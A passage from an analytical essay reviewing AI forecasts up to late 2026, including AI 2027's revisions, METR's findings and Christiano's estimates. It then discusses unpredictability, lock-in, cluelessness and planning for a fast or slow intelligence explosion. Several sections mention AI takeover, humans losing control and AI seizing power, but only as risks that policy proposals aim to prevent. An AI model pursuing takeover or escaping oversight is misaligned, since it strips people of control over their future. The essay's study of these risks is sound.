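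Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

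He traced his own errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 5%, so the odds of solving a problem are 1 to 19, and these odds double every six weeks. After the first six weeks, the score is 9.5%. A forecaster who assumes the score will keep rising by 4.5 points every six weeks expects about 50% after 60 weeks. By then the odds have doubled ten times and the score is 98%.

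The forecast is wrong by nearly half the scale, even though the underlying progress kept the same pace. On FrontierMath, scores rose from 40% to 94% in at most nine months, which is between four and five doublings of the odds.

The largest error concerned open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early. He had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas.

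Other reviews found errors in the opposite direction. *2025 in AI predictions* concluded that most notable predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI's capabilities. It attributed this partly to selection, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Everyone on a panel answers the same questions, so the panel's average is less likely to have that bias.

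In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews judged the predictions for 2025 that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 to be very accurate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected two years ahead that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026, while actual spending was heading for $650–700 billion. AI forecasters seem to do well over about a year and much worse over three, which fits a short event horizon whose length varies a lot with the quantity being forecast.

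Forecasters who agreed on the state of AI could still disagree about what would happen next. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts surveyed thought it more likely than not that AI progress would become three times as fast, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

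### AI 2027 against events

The best-known detailed forecast of a take-off came from Kokotajlo, who had an earlier forecasting success. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, predicted what would happen in each year up to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It describes AI automating coding and then all AI research during 2027, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. This was harder to get right than the 2021 essay because it continues through an intelligence explosion, which has no precedent. The title also misled people, because the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing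 AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and later medians for others on the team, and suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in its first year. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. The scenario put the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, at 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

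The result of one comparison depended on which version of the forecast was used. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as the team's intended curve, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures with little direct connection to AI's usefulness, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The measure closest to an intelligence explosion was how much AI was speeding up AI research, and the team's estimate of this was only 17% of what they had predicted. This was partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Revenue, which does reflect usefulness, was higher than forecast. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while AI 2027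 had forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company.

### The revision of 10 November 2026

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revise their forecasts for three milestones every few months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is so useful that the company would sooner lose all its human research staff than stop using AI for research, even if those staff were the best researchers in the world. A top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, so it could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters assume throughout that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

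| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All forecasters: likely during 2027 |
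| 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

The April revision followed faster progress in coding. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would have to do, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if progress had doubled and AI had caused 80% of the acceleration, AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the team had estimated that real progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, though they used a wider set of measures.

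Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Three months is less than one doubling of task length at the rate Kokotajlo was using, so if METR is right, the forecast failed well within a three-doubling view. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2, and a figure that low would have been much closer to what the model predicted.

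The team then tried several ways of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new estimate of 1.7, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

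Critics thought the revision went too far. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR's evidence concerned only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that outperforms experts in every field might require data from those fields, which better AI research would not supply. The assessment gave people who already doubted that step no new reason to believe in it. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also thought many people were only now making changes that earlier evidence had justified.

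Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' real work with AI. Extending the trend in METR's benchmark results to 1 September implied that models could do 27-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On Naam's reading of the companies' data, the equivalent task length for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also found that the gap was growing. Anthropic had not published comparable data, so its models might have been further ahead, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But these possibilities would have to explain a more than hundredfold difference. A forecast can underestimate progress on benchmarks while greatly overestimating progress on ordinary work in the same month.

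Even the remaining disagreement is narrower than it might seem. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by Patel (2026) on 27 November, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who does not expect full automation until around 2040, gave it about a 20% chance. Both thought that even 20% was high enough for the world to need a plan.

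### Christiano's forecasts, eight years apart

In 2018 Christiano expected a slow take-off and gave a fast one only about a 30% chance. By November 2026 he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, as he told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

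The new forecast is technically consistent with the old one. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027, world output might still take four years to double, while companies built factories and governments changed laws, before doubling again in one. By Christiano's test, that take-off would be slow. But he had expected a slow take-off because he thought weaker AI would transform the economy before superintelligence existed. With no large effect on output by late 2026, weaker AI would have very little time left to do so if superintelligence were a year away.

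His forecast also leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence does not arrive by November 2027, even without a slowdown. If it doesn't, he won't clearly have been wrong. Testing whether events he gives a one-in-three chance happen about a third of the time would take many such forecasts.

Christiano's view of the danger changed much less than the dates he predicted. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the world Christiano described was remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

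### Wrong dates and unknowable futures

Forecasters have judged their own uncertainty with mixed success. Three of Todd's five forecasts on the panel fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold. One miss of that size can be bad luck, but several in the same direction suggest that forecasters were too sure that AI would progress slowly.

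The AI Futures Project was more careful about dates than about the current pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's range, from January 2027 to April 2030, was far narrower, so events could more easily prove it wrong. Lifland's 43-year range was honest about the uncertainty, but it would have been little help to anyone choosing between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2050.

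Consistent errors are evidence against the idea that forecasting AI is hopeless. If forecasts were no better than guesses, panels would have no reason to repeatedly underestimate benchmark progress and revenue growth. Forecasters can correct a persistent bias, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he noticed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. The correction may stop working if the trend changes, but forecasters can check for that.

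Errors about dates are not evidence for strong unpredictability either. The AI researchers who answered "2054" knew what kind of event they were describing, but they seem to have got the date wrong. Strong unpredictability is a claim about the world after superintelligence. Every forecast with a known result so far concerns the world before it, so a good record up to 2026 cannot refute the claim. Testing it would require checking whether predictions about what superintelligent systems do, such as Bostrom's prediction that they would spread through space, come true more often than guesses.

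## Whether an unpredictable outcome leaves anything to plan for

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom argued that anyone who believed in strong unpredictability would have no reason to try to make superintelligence turn out well. If people can know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they cannot anticipate how anything they do now will affect it. They could not tell, for example, whether a law requiring AI companies to test their systems would make that world better or worse.

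The argument shows that if strong unpredictability is true, people have no reason to steer towards a good future. It does not show that strong unpredictability is false. Nor can it be refuted by insisting that people do have such reasons, because the main ground for thinking so is that they can foresee some effects of their actions. If strong unpredictability is true, they cannot foresee those effects in the world after superintelligence. Evidence against it has to come from elsewhere, for example from predictions like Bostrom's about space and competition.

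Sandberg and Hanson's complaint that calling the future "unknowable" stops people from thinking about it does not refute the claim either, since a claim can discourage thought and still be true. Talk of a horizon also does not always discourage thought. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, printed in *Import AI 477* a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" that he had given at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He quoted Vinge's line about models that must be discarded, declared that the singularity had begun, and then asked an audience of economists and bankers to prepare for science as a whole to speed up.

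Bostrom's argument also applies only to the effects of present actions on the world after superintelligence, and people have other things to care about.

### Reasons that survive even strong unpredictability

Even if strong unpredictability is true, forecasters can still use their ordinary methods for everything before superintelligence, and many of the dangers people fear from AI belong to that period. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of a few people using AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI could take control more easily with the help of willing people who already have some power. An engineered pandemic would not need superintelligence either.

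People can also affect when superintelligence arrives. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes a future in which humanity delays it until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Compared with superintelligence in 2028, this would give people 12 more years in a world they roughly understand, which is worth something whatever comes afterwards. Under strong unpredictability, though, those years would be the only known benefit. Nobody could say whether the delay would make the later world better, or how much good it would postpone.

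An event horizon can be a reason to prepare sooner. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett explains that the horizon matters for decisions because AI progress could come suddenly, and safety measures that rely on gradual progress would then fail. For example, a developer who tests each model before building the next assumes that the next will be only slightly stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door.

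Insurance works, however, because people know what they are insuring against. Householders can't tell when a fire will start, but they know what fire does and that water puts it out. People can prepare for superintelligence in much the same way if the event horizon hides only its date. If it also hides what superintelligence would do and what would restrain it, people know that they should prepare but don't know how to do it.

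Caring about who builds superintelligence, and with what safeguards, makes sense only if these choices change the later world in some foreseeable direction. Strong unpredictability rules this out, but weaker versions do not. Vinge still leaned towards the strong version in 1998, but his remark that speculation about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death in a slow take-off fits only a weaker version. A slow take-off would give people time to act on their speculation, but that would help only if some of it could be right.

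### Tracks and lock-in

Bostrom's track hypothesis explains how someone could foresee the broad outcome but not the details. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have technology advanced enough to make the world fit its values. It would have its creators' values, unless they made a serious mistake, and it would not abandon those values just because it was intelligent. He thought the urge to rebel and find a worthier purpose was at most a feature of human psychology. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people at the time. Each of these values defines a track, and once the world is on one, it moves towards the outcome that contains the most of that value.

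A forecaster who knew the track could still know almost nothing else. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize pleasure in the universe. People might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and they could not imagine what it would feel like to live in that universe. But they would know that the universe would not end up full of suffering.

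The assumption about creators' values looks weaker in 2026 than in 1998. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to make as many park benches as possible, and said it was hard to see why anybody would choose to build one. Developers today train an AI rather than writing its values into it line by line, and then try to find out what they have made. Unintended values are therefore a central worry, and they add tracks that nobody would have chosen and nobody can fully list beforehand. These tracks make forecasting harder, but they affect planning less, because if most of them are bad for people, a planner has reason to avoid them all without knowing which is most likely.

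The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values determines the outcome. Several superintelligences with different aims might bargain or fight, and the result might match none of their values.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long a society could stay on one course. Past regimes changed because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, people forgot or reinterpreted the founders' intentions, and rivals conquered them. An institution run by AI might avoid all of these causes of change. It could store exact digital copies of its founding values in many places and correct any errors in them. When a new situation arose, it could run an unaltered copy of a mind that held those values and ask it how to apply them. If the institution also controlled enough of the world's resources, no rival on Earth could overthrow it. Finnveden,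 Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

This is a claim about what would be possible, and it assumes that people can align AI with the chosen values. It doesn't imply that anyone would want to fix the future this way, or that one institution would gain enough power to do so. In an earlier Cold Takes post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on Riedel's informal notes.

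Lock-in would fix some features of the world without making the rest predictable. The United States Constitution has governed how the country passes laws for more than two centuries, but nobody who signed it could have foreseen the laws. A planner who affects what gets locked in could therefore influence a mostly unimaginable world for a very long time. Mistakes would last just as long, which is a reason to avoid locking anything in before people have had time to think about it.

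### Which way an action pushes

Suppose that a good track is worth 100 units and a bad one 0, and that the world is equally likely to end up on either. An action that uses up 1 unit raises the chance of the good track from 50% to 52%. The expected value rises from 50 to 52, so the net gain is 1. Now suppose that nobody can tell whether the action raises the chance to 52% or lowers it to 48%. The two possibilities cancel, and the expected result is a loss of the 1 unit used up by the action.

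Both planners agree about the stakes, the cost and the strength of the effect. They differ only about its sign.

| Confidence that the action pushes the right way | Net result if the good track is worth 100 | Net result if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1 | +19 |
| 75% | 0 | +9 |
| 60% | −0.6 | +3 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 |

A planner needs less confidence when the stakes are higher. The break-even point falls from 75% to 52.5% when the good track is worth ten times as much, but it never falls below 50%. Someone who has no idea whether their influence would be good or bad therefore cannot rely on the claim, sometimes made, that the future is so large that even a tiny influence on it must be worth a great deal. On Bostrom's argument, strong unpredictability would put everyone in that position.

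Philosophers call the problem cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and a hundred generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that countless ordinary actions have enormous unforeseeable consequences, so those people can foresee are only a tiny part of the total.

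Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are less troubling than they look. The bandit has no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to expect someone who would prevent one. These unknown effects cancel in expectation, so he can decide by what he can foresee. Greaves thought the real difficulty lay in cases where people have good reasons to expect effects in both directions. Paying for bed nets saves children from malaria, for example, but it may also change the size of the population, which could do good or harm over the long run. These effects don't automatically cancel, and people may not be able to assign them exact probabilities.

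In the worked example, a planner in this position might be able to estimate only that the action has a 40% to 80% chance of pushing the right way. If a good track is worth 100, the expected result is between a loss of 1.4 and a gain of 0.2, so the rule of choosing the highest expected value doesn't determine whether to act.

Much of AI policy resembles Greaves's harder case. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that merging all advanced AI development into one project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but also give too much power to whoever runs it. Giving legal rights to AI systems might reduce their incentive to seize power but also restrict the methods researchers can use to align them.

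Their suggestions for slowing an intelligence explosion include speeding up AI software research now. If researchers use up more of the possible improvements beforehand, less will remain when AI takes over the research, and the shortage of computing power should stop the explosion sooner. The size of this effect depends on how much improvement is possible. A tenfold gain made earlier would remove a sixth of the doublings at the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, a millionfold improvement, but only a sixteenth at the high end. Speeding up research now would also bring full automation closer, leaving less time to work on alignment. Other researchers who want people to have more time recommend a speed limit on AI progress instead, so people with the same aim can disagree about whether faster progress now would help.

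Sometimes a planner can find out before acting whether an action would push the outcome in the right direction. In the example, acting blindly at 50% confidence loses 1 on average. If the planner could learn the direction first and act only when it was right, the expected gain would be 0.5, so the research would be worth up to 0.5. This is why strong unpredictability differs so much in practice from ordinary ignorance. Research into the later world can be worthwhile if knowledge of it is hard to get, but is worthless if that knowledge is impossible to get.

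### How long an effect lasts

An action may make a good outcome more likely and still make no difference in the long run. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models this possibility with an action that makes the world slightly more likely to be in a good state than a bad one. Each year afterwards, there is a fixed chance, *d*, of an event that determines the world's state regardless of the action and so ends the action's effect. The effect survives for *t* years with probability e^(−*dt*) and lasts 1/*d* years on average, which is a century if *d* is 1% a year and a million years if *d* is one in a million.

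Small changes in *d* matter most if civilisation keeps growing. If a good world is worth the same amount every year, halving *d* doubles the expected benefit of the action. If civilisation spreads through space in all directions, its value may grow with the volume it fills, roughly as *t*³, and halving *d* makes the expected benefit about 16 times as large. Tarsney found that trying to influence the far future looked worthwhile if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable assumptions the case depended on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

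Tarsney's picture is closer to Hanson's fog than to Vinge's wall, because people's influence fades gradually instead of stopping suddenly at some date. Lock-in would make *d* extremely small, but an institution would have to survive until then to benefit. Suppose an institution founded today has a 5% chance of being destroyed by each year's worth of technological progress. At the old pace, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years. If AI packs a century of progress into those ten years, its chance is under 1%. A fast take-off would therefore make most present arrangements less likely to last, but the few that survived until lock-in would matter far more.

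The model also assumes that the action pushes in the right direction, so it doesn't help a planner who doesn't know which direction that is. It does help one who knows the direction but doubts that the effect will last.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

People who plan for floods, water shortages and climate change have methods for cases in which experts cannot agree on probabilities, a situation they call deep uncertainty. In the early 2000s, researchers at the American research institute RAND developed one such method, robust decision making. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, rather than a single forecast, and look for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them.

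The invented scores below show how this can work for take-off speed, with higher numbers being better.

| Policy | Score if take-off is slow | Score if take-off is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 90 | 20 |
| Cheap preparation | 88 | 50 |
| Expensive preparation | 70 | 60 |

Cheap preparation has the highest expected score for anyone who puts the chance of a fast take-off between about 6% and 64%. Two planners who put it at 10% and 60% could therefore agree on the policy while still disagreeing about the probability. A planner who refuses to give any probability might choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice. That is also cheap preparation, which can fall short by at most 10 points, compared with 20 for expensive preparation and 40 for waiting.

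The method removes the need to agree on probabilities, but someone still has to score the outcomes, judging, for instance, that cheap preparation would help in a fast take-off rather than make things worse. If the scores are supposed to include the value of the world after superintelligence, no one could fill in the table under strong unpredictability. If the unpredictability is milder and people know something about what would help, the table is useful even with rough numbers.

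Another approach is to decide beforehand what to watch for and how to respond. London's flood planners do this instead of relying on one forecast of sea level for the whole century. They monitor the water, keep several designs for new defences open, and work back from the date each would be needed to the date building must start. This suits a sea that rises by millimetres a year, but it works only if the time between the warning and the danger is longer than the time it takes to respond.

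In 1998 Vinge also recommended comparing scenarios to find symptoms worth watching. In one scenario, AI never reaches human level because of what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of what the hardware can do, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Repeated failures of large software projects would be weak evidence for this scenario, since he expected some failures in any case. A clearer sign that the singularity was coming would be engineers giving up fully predictable designs for methods closer to biology. After ten or fifteen years, animal terms might then be the best way to describe the most powerful systems.

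Deep learning, in which engineers train a large network instead of writing out its rules, spread quickly after 2012 and fits that sign fairly well. Vinge also suggested watching for persistent unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. By late 2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research but had not had a large effect on employment. His symptoms therefore did not all appear together, and anyone relying on the labour market for a warning would not yet have had one.

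RAND has since applied similar thinking to superintelligence in its proposal for a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 473*. The United States would spend money now to keep its options open because so much about the next stage of take-off is unknown. The government would develop ways to monitor leading AI systems and the computing power behind them, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. These would be useful in many futures. But the strategy is meant both to secure an American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with some control over its future, and these aims may conflict. Preparing to win a race could convince a rival that a race has begun, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

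### What can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be much better than people at solving problems, people might reasonably leave some problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a common but more extreme view, that alignment is the only problem that needs work today. On this view, if people fail to align superintelligence, they lose control and nothing else matters, and if they succeed, superintelligence can deal with everything else.

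They accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra effort on searching for drugs by hand helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

Other problems may arrive before AI can help with them. For example, AI might be able to manipulate public debate before anyone can use AI to protect it. A faster take-off might shorten this dangerous period. Suppose AI becomes able to cause a problem one doubling of capability before it can help with it. Cutting the doubling time from a year to a month would then cut society's exposure from a year to a month. But governments still need time to buy, trust and use the new AI, and that time may not shrink at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British civil servants in sensitive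 areas could not easily use the best publicly available models.

Some opportunities disappear before superintelligence could use them. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes, and countries may make major new agreements about space by around 2027. Those agreements may still apply when AI makes it practical to mine asteroids or send missions to other stars. Treaties also take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn, and most of the politicians and executives in charge during a short take-off will already be in their posts when it starts.

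Another opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each agree to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever reaches superintelligence first. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of such wealth is worth far more to it than the last. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, that fifth would be 20 times today's economy. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The sides must also trust each other's promises, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making them credible is very hard. A slow take-off does not necessarily leave more time to reach this agreement, because the winner may become apparent years before superintelligence arrives.

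People can also improve the help AI will eventually give. Developers have to decide whether an AI adviser will flatter a politician or raise objections, and what it should do if a president gives an order that may break the constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to settle such questions early because the answers affect nearly every later decision.

These recommendations rely on guesses about the order in which AI's abilities will arrive. To show how poor such guesses can be, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of intellectual progress happening between 1925 and 1935. Someone in 1925 could have prepared in some ways, but could not have come close to foreseeing many of the most important ideas and problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour measures that improve decisions in general over detailed plans for particular problems, because better decisions could also help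 with problems nobody has thought of. "Better decisions" is a vague goal, and a tool that helps wise officials could also help malicious ones. But this advice depends less on a correct picture of the later world than almost any alternative does.

### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a paper by more than 20 researchers on the possibility that AI would set off an intelligence explosion by automating AI research. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they wrote, "the window for action may close." Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote in a personal capacity. Greaves, who had distinguished the two kinds of cluelessness, was also an author.

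*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports a warning from researchers who cited Anthropic's figures. According to Anthropic, AI did 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. Some tentative extrapolations suggested that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months. The researchers still considered an explosion far from certain. Too little computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or lengthy training runs could each prevent one.

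The closing window is a possible point of no return, not a limit on what can be predicted. The researchers outline what they fear would follow: AI changing the world faster than society can adapt, people losing control of AI, and checks on power weakening. Their argument doesn't require a detailed forecast of life after superintelligence, but it does depend on later action being much harder, which rapid AI progress alone does not prove. A government able to shut down data centres could still act during an intelligence explosion if it knew one was under way.

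An intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Experts disagree about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same new data differently. This makes it harder to rely on one of the least demanding kinds of preparation, a commitment that takes effect only after some warning sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on a trigger that would mark the start of the explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. That would at least stop people from changing the threshold later. But if the chosen measure is a poor one, the trigger may come too late or not at all.

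GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* recommends that governments learn how far AI has automated AI research, for instance by placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring those companies to report the pace of progress. It also calls for ways to constrain an explosion, including safety requirements, a speed limit on growth in capabilities, the option to shut down dangerous experiments and international agreements to slow down. It advises making emergency plans for AI-driven attacks, mass unemployment and a loss of control.

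The case for better information depends least on predictions, because people who expect an explosion and people who don't would both make better decisions with it. It still carries a risk, since auditors might leak secrets that would speed up rivals. A speed limit is easier to dispute, because a country that adopted one alone might lose its lead to a less careful country. The researchers therefore also want agreements that each side can verify.

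### Acting now or waiting

Take-off speed affects a planner's choices mainly by changing the value of waiting. In the earlier example, an action costs 1 and shifts the chance of a track worth 100 by two percentage points. A planner who is 80% confident that the action raises that chance expects a gain of 0.2 from acting now. Waiting until the direction is clear would raise the expected gain to 0.8, if the action is still possible by then. Waiting is therefore better if the probability that the action will still be possible is above 25%. A planner who is 95% confident expects to gain 0.8 by acting now and 0.95 by waiting, so should wait only if that probability is above 84%.

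In a slow take-off, it makes sense to postpone actions whose effects are doubtful. People can learn from weaker systems and smaller disasters, and commitments that depend on warning signs have time to work. AI itself might help people find out whether a policy helps or harms. In a fast take-off, most of that learning would come too late. People would have to rely on whatever was already in place, so actions with fairly clear benefits become more urgent. Having less time does not improve actions with doubtful benefits, and the action in the example still loses 1 at 50% confidence.

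Whether a take-off counts as slow should depend on how long the preparations take. A three-year take-off leaves plenty of time to rewrite a company's testing rules, but perhaps not enough to negotiate a treaty and train the inspectors. Christiano's test would count many such take-offs as slow. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (September 2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual take-off, yet he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term". Expecting a gradual take-off is therefore not a reason for a planner to assume there is time to spare.

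People will also lose some of their influence as AI improves, however long that takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Companies need those researchers today, but the threat to leave will lose most of its force once AI can do their jobs. In a slow take-off, the researchers might have years to organise and to see which lines matter, while in a fast one they would have to agree on the lines before seeing the systems.

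Competition makes a fast take-off more dangerous. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be far safer, and he considered a hard take-off during an arms race one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two states, each convinced that the first to build superintelligence would win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to its final hours, when both take very big chances. They would have to reach an agreement before that stage, because neither could stop to negotiate once it began.

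Setting rules early risks locking in bad ones, because a rule can last for decades, as the Outer Space Treaty has. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could be temporary, or could begin only when an intelligence explosion starts or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. In a slow take-off, governments could review a temporary rule several times and correct it. In a fast one, a rule due to expire after ten years might become obsolete within months, or might lapse in the middle of the explosion, when nobody has time to renew it. Reviewing the rule after a set amount of AI progress would avoid this problem, but only if governments could agree on how to measure that progress.
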